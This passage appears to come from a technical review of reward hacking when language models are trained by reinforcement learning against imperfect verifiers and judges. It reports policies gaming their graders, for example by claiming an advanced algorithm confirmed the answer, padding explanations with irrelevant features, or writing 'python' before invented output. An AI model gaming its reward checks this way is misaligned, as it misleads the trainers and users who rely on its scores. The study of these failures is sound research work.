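In one run with 256 answers per update, the policy claimed that an advanced algorithm had confirmed its answer 2.13% of the time, and the judge accepted this on 61% of problems. The policy asserted that its answer followed from well-known theorems 0.59% of the time, and the judge accepted that on 90%. The exposures are

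$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$$

The policy started exploiting the first pattern at update 60, even though an audit of the judge alone would have identified the second as the bigger danger.

Without prompting, the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of the 14 patterns under study in only 19 of about 175,000 answers. To test the measure, Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns at different rates in a short round of fine-tuning before training with GRPO. They ran 36 main experiments with seven judges, and the policy exploited the judge in 12 of them. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. Predictions based only on the false-positive rate were right in 6, and those based only on the policy's own tendency were right in 2.

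Three of the judges were not used to develop the exposure measure. With a threshold of 1.92 taken from the other four judges, exposure correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs. It also identified the first exploited pattern in all five runs where exploitation occurred, while the false-positive rate alone did so in three. On AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, exposure scored 0.995 and the false-positive rate 0.979. That difference could be due to chance, so the other runs provide stronger support for including the policy's tendency. With its reasoning mode off, one of these three judges, the 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a lone "{" as the right answer on 84.7% of problems.

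Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted answer gets the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

At the start of training, the exploitable judges accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.8 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. Training therefore reinforces an exploit much more strongly when honest attempts usually fail. The same applies to step verifiers, which are attractive mainly because they provide a signal on hard problems.

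Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more readily took over later, once only ten updates after the first. The measure also covers only patterns that someone has thought to test, and the added fine-tuning made those patterns far more common than they naturally were. Before that fine-tuning, the policy's exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every pattern every time. Extrapolating the fitted relation between exposure and timing to that level puts the first exploit at around update 10,000, but the runs lasted only 300 updates and the relation may not hold that far out. Other policies can find an exploit without such fine-tuning, as the one that Zhao and colleagues trained did with "Thought process:".

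### A proof verifier and a check on its complaints

Ten months after rejecting learned verifiers for its reasoning model, DeepSeek trained one for proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and then predict the score. With $s$ as the expert's score and $s'$ as the verifier's, its reward was

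$$1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward ignores the list of faults, so a verifier that correctly scores a flawed proof 0 gets full reward even if it invented the flaw it reports. To fix this, Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, a second model that reads the assessment and scores whether the reported faults exist and justify the verdict. They trained it on assessments that experts had graded. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero.

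The average quality of the verifier's assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier measured that quality after the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the rise could partly reflect exploitation of the meta-verifier.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that the loophole is real. It trained judges to choose between two responses and compared their reasons with those of human experts. Rewarding only the right choice made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and the overlap with the experts' reasons fell from 25% to 21%. Multiplying the reward for the choice by a score for the reasons raised the overlap to 37%. It also raised one judge's accuracy on a difficult benchmark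 from 75.7% to 82.0%, and a policy trained with that judge did better at creative writing. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge's choices then contradicted its own reasons.

### Training the proof writer

The policy in *DeepSeekMath-V2* writes a proof, then an assessment of its own proof in the verifier's format. Its reward is

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

Now $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the policy gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. If the policy writes a hopeless proof and gives it a perfect score, the reward is 0. If it accurately lists the faults instead, the reward is 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1. Shao and colleagues added the second term because the policy tended to label its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors.

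But the honesty term rewards self-assessments that match the verifier's, so when the verifier is wrong, it rewards the policy for repeating the error. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1. A policy that reports the flaw and gives itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that calls the proof perfect can earn the full 1.

Much depends, then, on keeping the verifier accurate as the proofs improve. Shao and colleagues retrained it on new proofs in several rounds and gradually automated the labelling:

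1. The verifier assesses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every assessment that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the assessments with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the data.

Repeating the assessment helps catch flaws that the verifier finds only occasionally. If one assessment finds a flaw 20% of the time, at least one of 16 will find it 97% of the time. Proofs whose flaws the verifier never finds still get a score of 1, and the next round trains the verifier to accept them. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figures.

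Under expert grading, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it refined a pool of 64 proofs for up to 16 rounds, with 64 assessments of each proof, and submitted the highest-scoring one. These results are fairly strong evidence against severe exploitation. If the policy had learned to write empty or bogus proofs that the verifier scored highly, this search would have selected them, and the experts would have rejected them.

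*DeepSeekMath-V2* provides weaker evidence about ordinary samples. The verifier graded the tests of single attempts, including the comparison in which the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, so those results would look good even if the policy had partly learned to exploit the verifier. Shao and colleagues also don't track expert scores against verifier scores during training, and they don't train a proof writer without the meta-verifier, without the self-assessment or without the fresh labels. The combination worked, but the paper provides no evidence about which safeguard to choose if a trainer can use only one.

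## Training against verifiers whose errors are known exactly

Proofs have no exact score, so a trainer who relies on a learned verifier can't tell directly how much of a rise in reward reflects better proofs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, from November 2026, avoids this problem by using a task in which a program computes the true reward of every sampled text. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on that exact reward, then on versions they had corrupted in seven ways.

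### An exact score for reasons

The model explains access-control decisions, such as why a system blocked an AI agent from sending an email. A list of rules decides each case from ten features, including the tool, the user's role and the level of authentication. The features' values have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all to find which features settle a decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are, but would not if any feature were removed from the set.

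The true reward is the F1 score (the harmonic mean) of two quantities, with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision:

$$P = \frac{\text{cited features that belong to some minimal reason}}{\text{all cited features}}, \qquad R = \text{largest share of any one minimal reason that the text cites}$$

One policy explained a blocked email by citing eight features, among them the sender's role, the lack of authentication and two earlier violations. Only three of the eight mattered. The precision $P$ was therefore 3/8 and the recall $R$ was 1, which gives

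$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.375 \times 1}{0.375 + 1} \approx 0.55$$

Citing only the three relevant features would have scored 1. The verifier used to train this policy gave the padded text a perfect score because it measured only how close the cited features came to guaranteeing the decision. Adding features never weakens that guarantee.

### Selection error and its sign

Before training, the researchers tested each corrupted verifier on faithful, padded and incomplete texts whose true rewards were known. They paired texts with different true rewards and measured the selection error, which is how often the verifier gave the worse text the higher score, with a tie counting as half. They also averaged the verifier's score minus the true reward. A verifier is optimistic if that average is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

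Suppose a decision has one minimal reason, made up of three features. In the table, only the 0.70 is invented.

| Explanation | True reward | Score from the padding-blind verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the three features | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cites two of them | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Cites all three and five others | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The verifier orders the first two texts correctly, ties the first with the third, and wrongly ranks the third above the second. Its selection error is $(0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5$, and its average error is +0.12, so it is optimistic.

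The selection error matters because shifting every score in a group by the same amount leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, while swapping the scores of a better and a worse answer pushes the policy toward the worse one.

### What each corruption did

Each run used gradient clipping and lasted 150 updates, with eight explanations per update. The true reward started at 0.731, measured on 96 cases with access rules that the policy had not trained on. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two random seeds.

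| Verifier | Selection error | Average error | True reward after training | Updates without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Blind to padding | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
| 5% noise | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
| 15% noise | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
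| 30% noise | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
| One access rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Merges similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

Training with the exact verifier raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. With the padding-blind verifier, the true reward fell to 0.667 in the first run while the verifier's score reached 0.940. The policy in that run cited more and more features, but its explanations got slightly shorter, so monitoring length would not have revealed the exploit. The recall-only verifier, which also has no penalty for irrelevant features, led to the same behaviour.

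Checking only the decision left little training signal. Almost every explanation named the right decision, so all eight explanations usually scored 1, and 137 of the 150 updates were empty. Dropping a rule made the scores far too low but barely changed the ranking, and did little harm.

The language-model judge also did no visible harm in a single run, but its task was unusually easy. It only had to list the features that a text cited, and the program still determined which of them mattered. The sign of the judge's error also depended on the texts. It was pessimistic on the test texts but optimistic on the policy's own explanations at the start of training, where it gave an average of 0.884 against a true 0.731. The researchers had expected exploitation because of this optimism, but the low selection error predicted the outcome better.

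They summarise the runs with a formula. The damage is the average true reward of the exact runs minus that of the run in question, and

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of updates that carried a signal. The fitted $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so optimistic errors look 2.3 times as harmful.

That ratio depends heavily on the weighting by $u$. The padding-blind verifier and 15% noise had similar selection errors and did about the same total damage, roughly 0.2 in each run, but the padding-blind verifier did it in fewer useful updates. Refitting the published figures without $u$ gives slopes of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, which reverses the order, mainly because of the starved run.

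### A second implementation

The researchers then rewrote the training code for different software and hardware, added a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, and saw the same kinds of failure. The padding-blind verifier lowered the true reward relative to an exact run in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven.

The damage was smaller in the replications, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally. The trained adapter's size and numerical precision did not explain the difference, but the policy's starting ability had some effect. The damage was smallest, at 0.017, for a weak version of Phi, and rose to 0.087 when that model was given longer supervised training beforehand. A policy may have to be fairly competent before it can exploit this verifier.

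These runs give better evidence than the formula does that optimistic errors are worse. With matched settings and two seeds, the padding-blind verifier reduced performance by 0.083 and 0.093, while 15% noise reduced it by only 0.018 and 0.012, although the two have similar selection errors. The fitted ratio was 3.2, but its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5, so only the direction of the difference is reasonably secure.

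The optimiser also mattered. In an earlier setup without gradient clipping, the run with 15% noise ended at 0.083 instead of 0.678. The difference can't all be attributed to clipping, because that setup also had twice the learning rate and half as many explanations per update, and the score comes from only eight cases. One run with the exact verifier also collapsed in the earlier setup, to 0.401.

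Even an exact reward depends on the choice of what to measure. On five real access policies, the padding model cited nearly every feature and got the highest average F1, 0.779, against 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact reward. The differences are within the margin of error. The policies involve only three to ten features each, so citing them all probably carries little penalty.

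### Noise that averages out

The damage from 15% noise in the original runs seems to contradict the findings of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, rewarded it for passing unit tests, and corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, each group of answers had a probability $p$ of having every result reversed. Reversing all the results in a group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$, so the average advantage is

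$$(1-p)\,A + p\,(-A) = (1-2p)\,A$$

At $p = 0.2$, the average update still points in the right direction, but at 60% of its noise-free size. The measured drop in test score was under 1 percentage point at every rate tested up to 20%, and 2 points at 30%. At 40% the results were much worse. The test set had only 90 problems, so the estimates are imprecise. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

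Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise, because the answers' positions relative to one another all reverse together. Plesner and colleagues also tried less orderly forms at a rate of 10%, mostly with two seeds each. The final reward was 0.884 without noise and 0.883 with whole groups reversed, but 0.863 with individual answers reversed and 0.852 with individual test results reversed.

The noise in the access-control task is most like the last of these. It flips whether each of the ten features counts as cited, so a 15% rate alters $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%, of the explanations. That is a very different amount of noise from the 20% rate in the Python runs, so the results don't conflict.

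Other work on random errors is also fairly reassuring, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) summarises two examples. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) argues that training tolerates randomly flipping up to 40% of the labels. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues) concludes from a theoretical model that random errors merely slow learning, provided the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

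*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added random errors to the answer check on GSM8K and found, less reassuringly, that sampling many more answers per question didn't close the resulting gap in accuracy. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, wrongly rejecting right answers did more harm in that study than wrongly accepting wrong ones. A policy can't learn to seek out wrong acceptances that occur at random, which may be why this looks like the opposite of the access-control result.

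### Errors that a policy can aim for

Egashira and colleagues directly tested the difference between random and systematic errors. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if its probability depends on the question and the text. A learned verifier's errors are mostly systematic, because it usually gives similar texts similar scores.

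The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table gives the percentage of right answers on new questions after 500 updates with each verifier.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
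| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half its right answers. Systematically rejecting right answers did little lasting harm because the policies learned to avoid the kinds of answers that were rejected. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, and Qwen switched to Chinese. Systematically accepting wrong answers did much more harm, leaving accuracy far below that of the run with an exact verifier or destroying it.

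The two trigger words had different effects because they accompanied different ways of answering. A policy that opened with "Certainly" usually did the sum properly, while one that wrote "python" produced some code followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain a pattern. If two of four answers are right, the right ones each have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so a pattern found in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +1/3.

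They trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. Four of them show the range:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The third phrase comes from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt without answering. The fourth phrase was just as closely linked to wrong answers, but it was rare enough at the start that the policy dropped it before learning to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure similarly counts how often a policy produces a pattern. The conditional advantage adds an estimate of the harm if the policy adopts that pattern.

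The overall error rate does not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This verifier made fewer errors at the start of training but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

An exploit's effect on training also depends on how reliably it works. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was slow but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policy didn't learn the exploit at all, presumably because right answers always earned the reward.

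### When a cheap judge was good enough

Real judges make both random and systematic errors. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. A range of language models graded the answers against lists of criteria during training. Three of the strongest models available to the team then scored the trained policies.

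Gemma 4 26B, an open model, was the best value as a judge. Policies trained with it scored on average 1 point lower, on a 100-point scale, than those trained with the best judge for each test. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three reference judges. But the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, so another trainer could not have known to choose it in advance. A still cheaper selection rule lost 6.2 points on one set of medical questions, more than half of the available improvement.

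Their results also support the argument that an error rate alone isn't enough to judge a verifier. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 against the reference judges. Training an 8-billion-parameter policy with Gemma as the verifier worked well, but training it with Qwen3 8B, the policy's own starting model, left it worse than before.

The earlier coding study also includes two runs with language-model judges, which predicted whether a program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true reward peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising.

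There is evidence that imperfect verifiers suffice, but it covers less than the papers' titles suggest. The controlled noise in the coding study was random, and Plesner and colleagues state that it does not model persistent blind spots. The study with cheap judges included systematic errors, but it measured success with other language models, which may share the training judge's biases, and it did not test specifically for exploitation. Its runs were also planned for only about 100 updates, and exploitation can start much later, as it did in one of PURE's verifier-only runs.

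### Audits during training

Testing a verifier's selection error in advance requires texts with known true rewards, and those texts may not resemble what the policy later writes. An alternative is to add some correct judgements during training. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifiers with an exact one. When every tenth update used the exact verifier, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but the "python" run still collapsed unless every second update used it. The policies usually kept the trigger word but also learned to solve the problem. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so nearly all the useful signal came from the exact updates.

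Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain mathematically why some outside judgement is necessary. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They study gradient flow, an idealised form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and a verifier that accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones. Let $p_G$ be the probability of a right answer, $p_H$ that of an accepted error, and $p$ their sum. In their simplest example, with one question and three possible responses (right, wrongly accepted and rejected), the balance between the first two changes at the rate

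$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)\,(p_H - p_G)$$

If the policy starts with 20% right answers and 30% accepted errors, the rate is +0.05 and the errors take a growing share. If the two figures are swapped, the rate is −0.05 and the right answers gain share. This happens because the verifier rewards both equally, so the more common kind gains share. In a real model, responses also share parameters, so an update that favours right answers over rejected ones may also favour errors over right answers. In one simulation where errors started as 30% of accepted answers, accuracy rose and then fell, much like the overoptimisation curve.

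Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal these errors. Two worlds can have the same policy and verifier, even though every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same scores in both, so training produces the same texts, rewards and gradients, and any alarm based on them goes off in both worlds or in neither. For the same reason, a KL penalty can't guarantee fewer errors without also losing right answers. The proof assumes no other knowledge of the task, so it doesn't cover cases where someone reads the samples and can recognise a wrong answer.

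Their remedy uses audits, which are checks of whether accepted answers are truly right. It adds a correction to each update:

$$u = -\lambda\, P_\perp \nabla p_{\text{audited}}$$

Here $\nabla p_{\text{audited}}$ is the direction that makes the errors found by the audits more likely, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. $P_\perp$ removes the part of that direction that would change the total acceptance rate. Because the correction leaves that rate unchanged, any probability it takes from accepted errors must go to right answers. The guarantee holds only if the audits cover the errors the policy makes and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the verifier's reward.

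In one test, Qwen2-0.5B was trained to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct only for those two. With plain GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final answers, but only 2.2% were right. With the correction, 97.2% were right when audits covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they covered a quarter of them.

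The quarter is the more informative figure, since auditing every accepted answer amounts to having an exact verifier. But the test favoured partial audits. The prompts offered one obvious way to cheat, copying the hint, so a sample of the errors probably represented the rest well. A policy that keeps finding new exploits would be harder to correct, because audits of its old errors may be little help in correcting the new ones.
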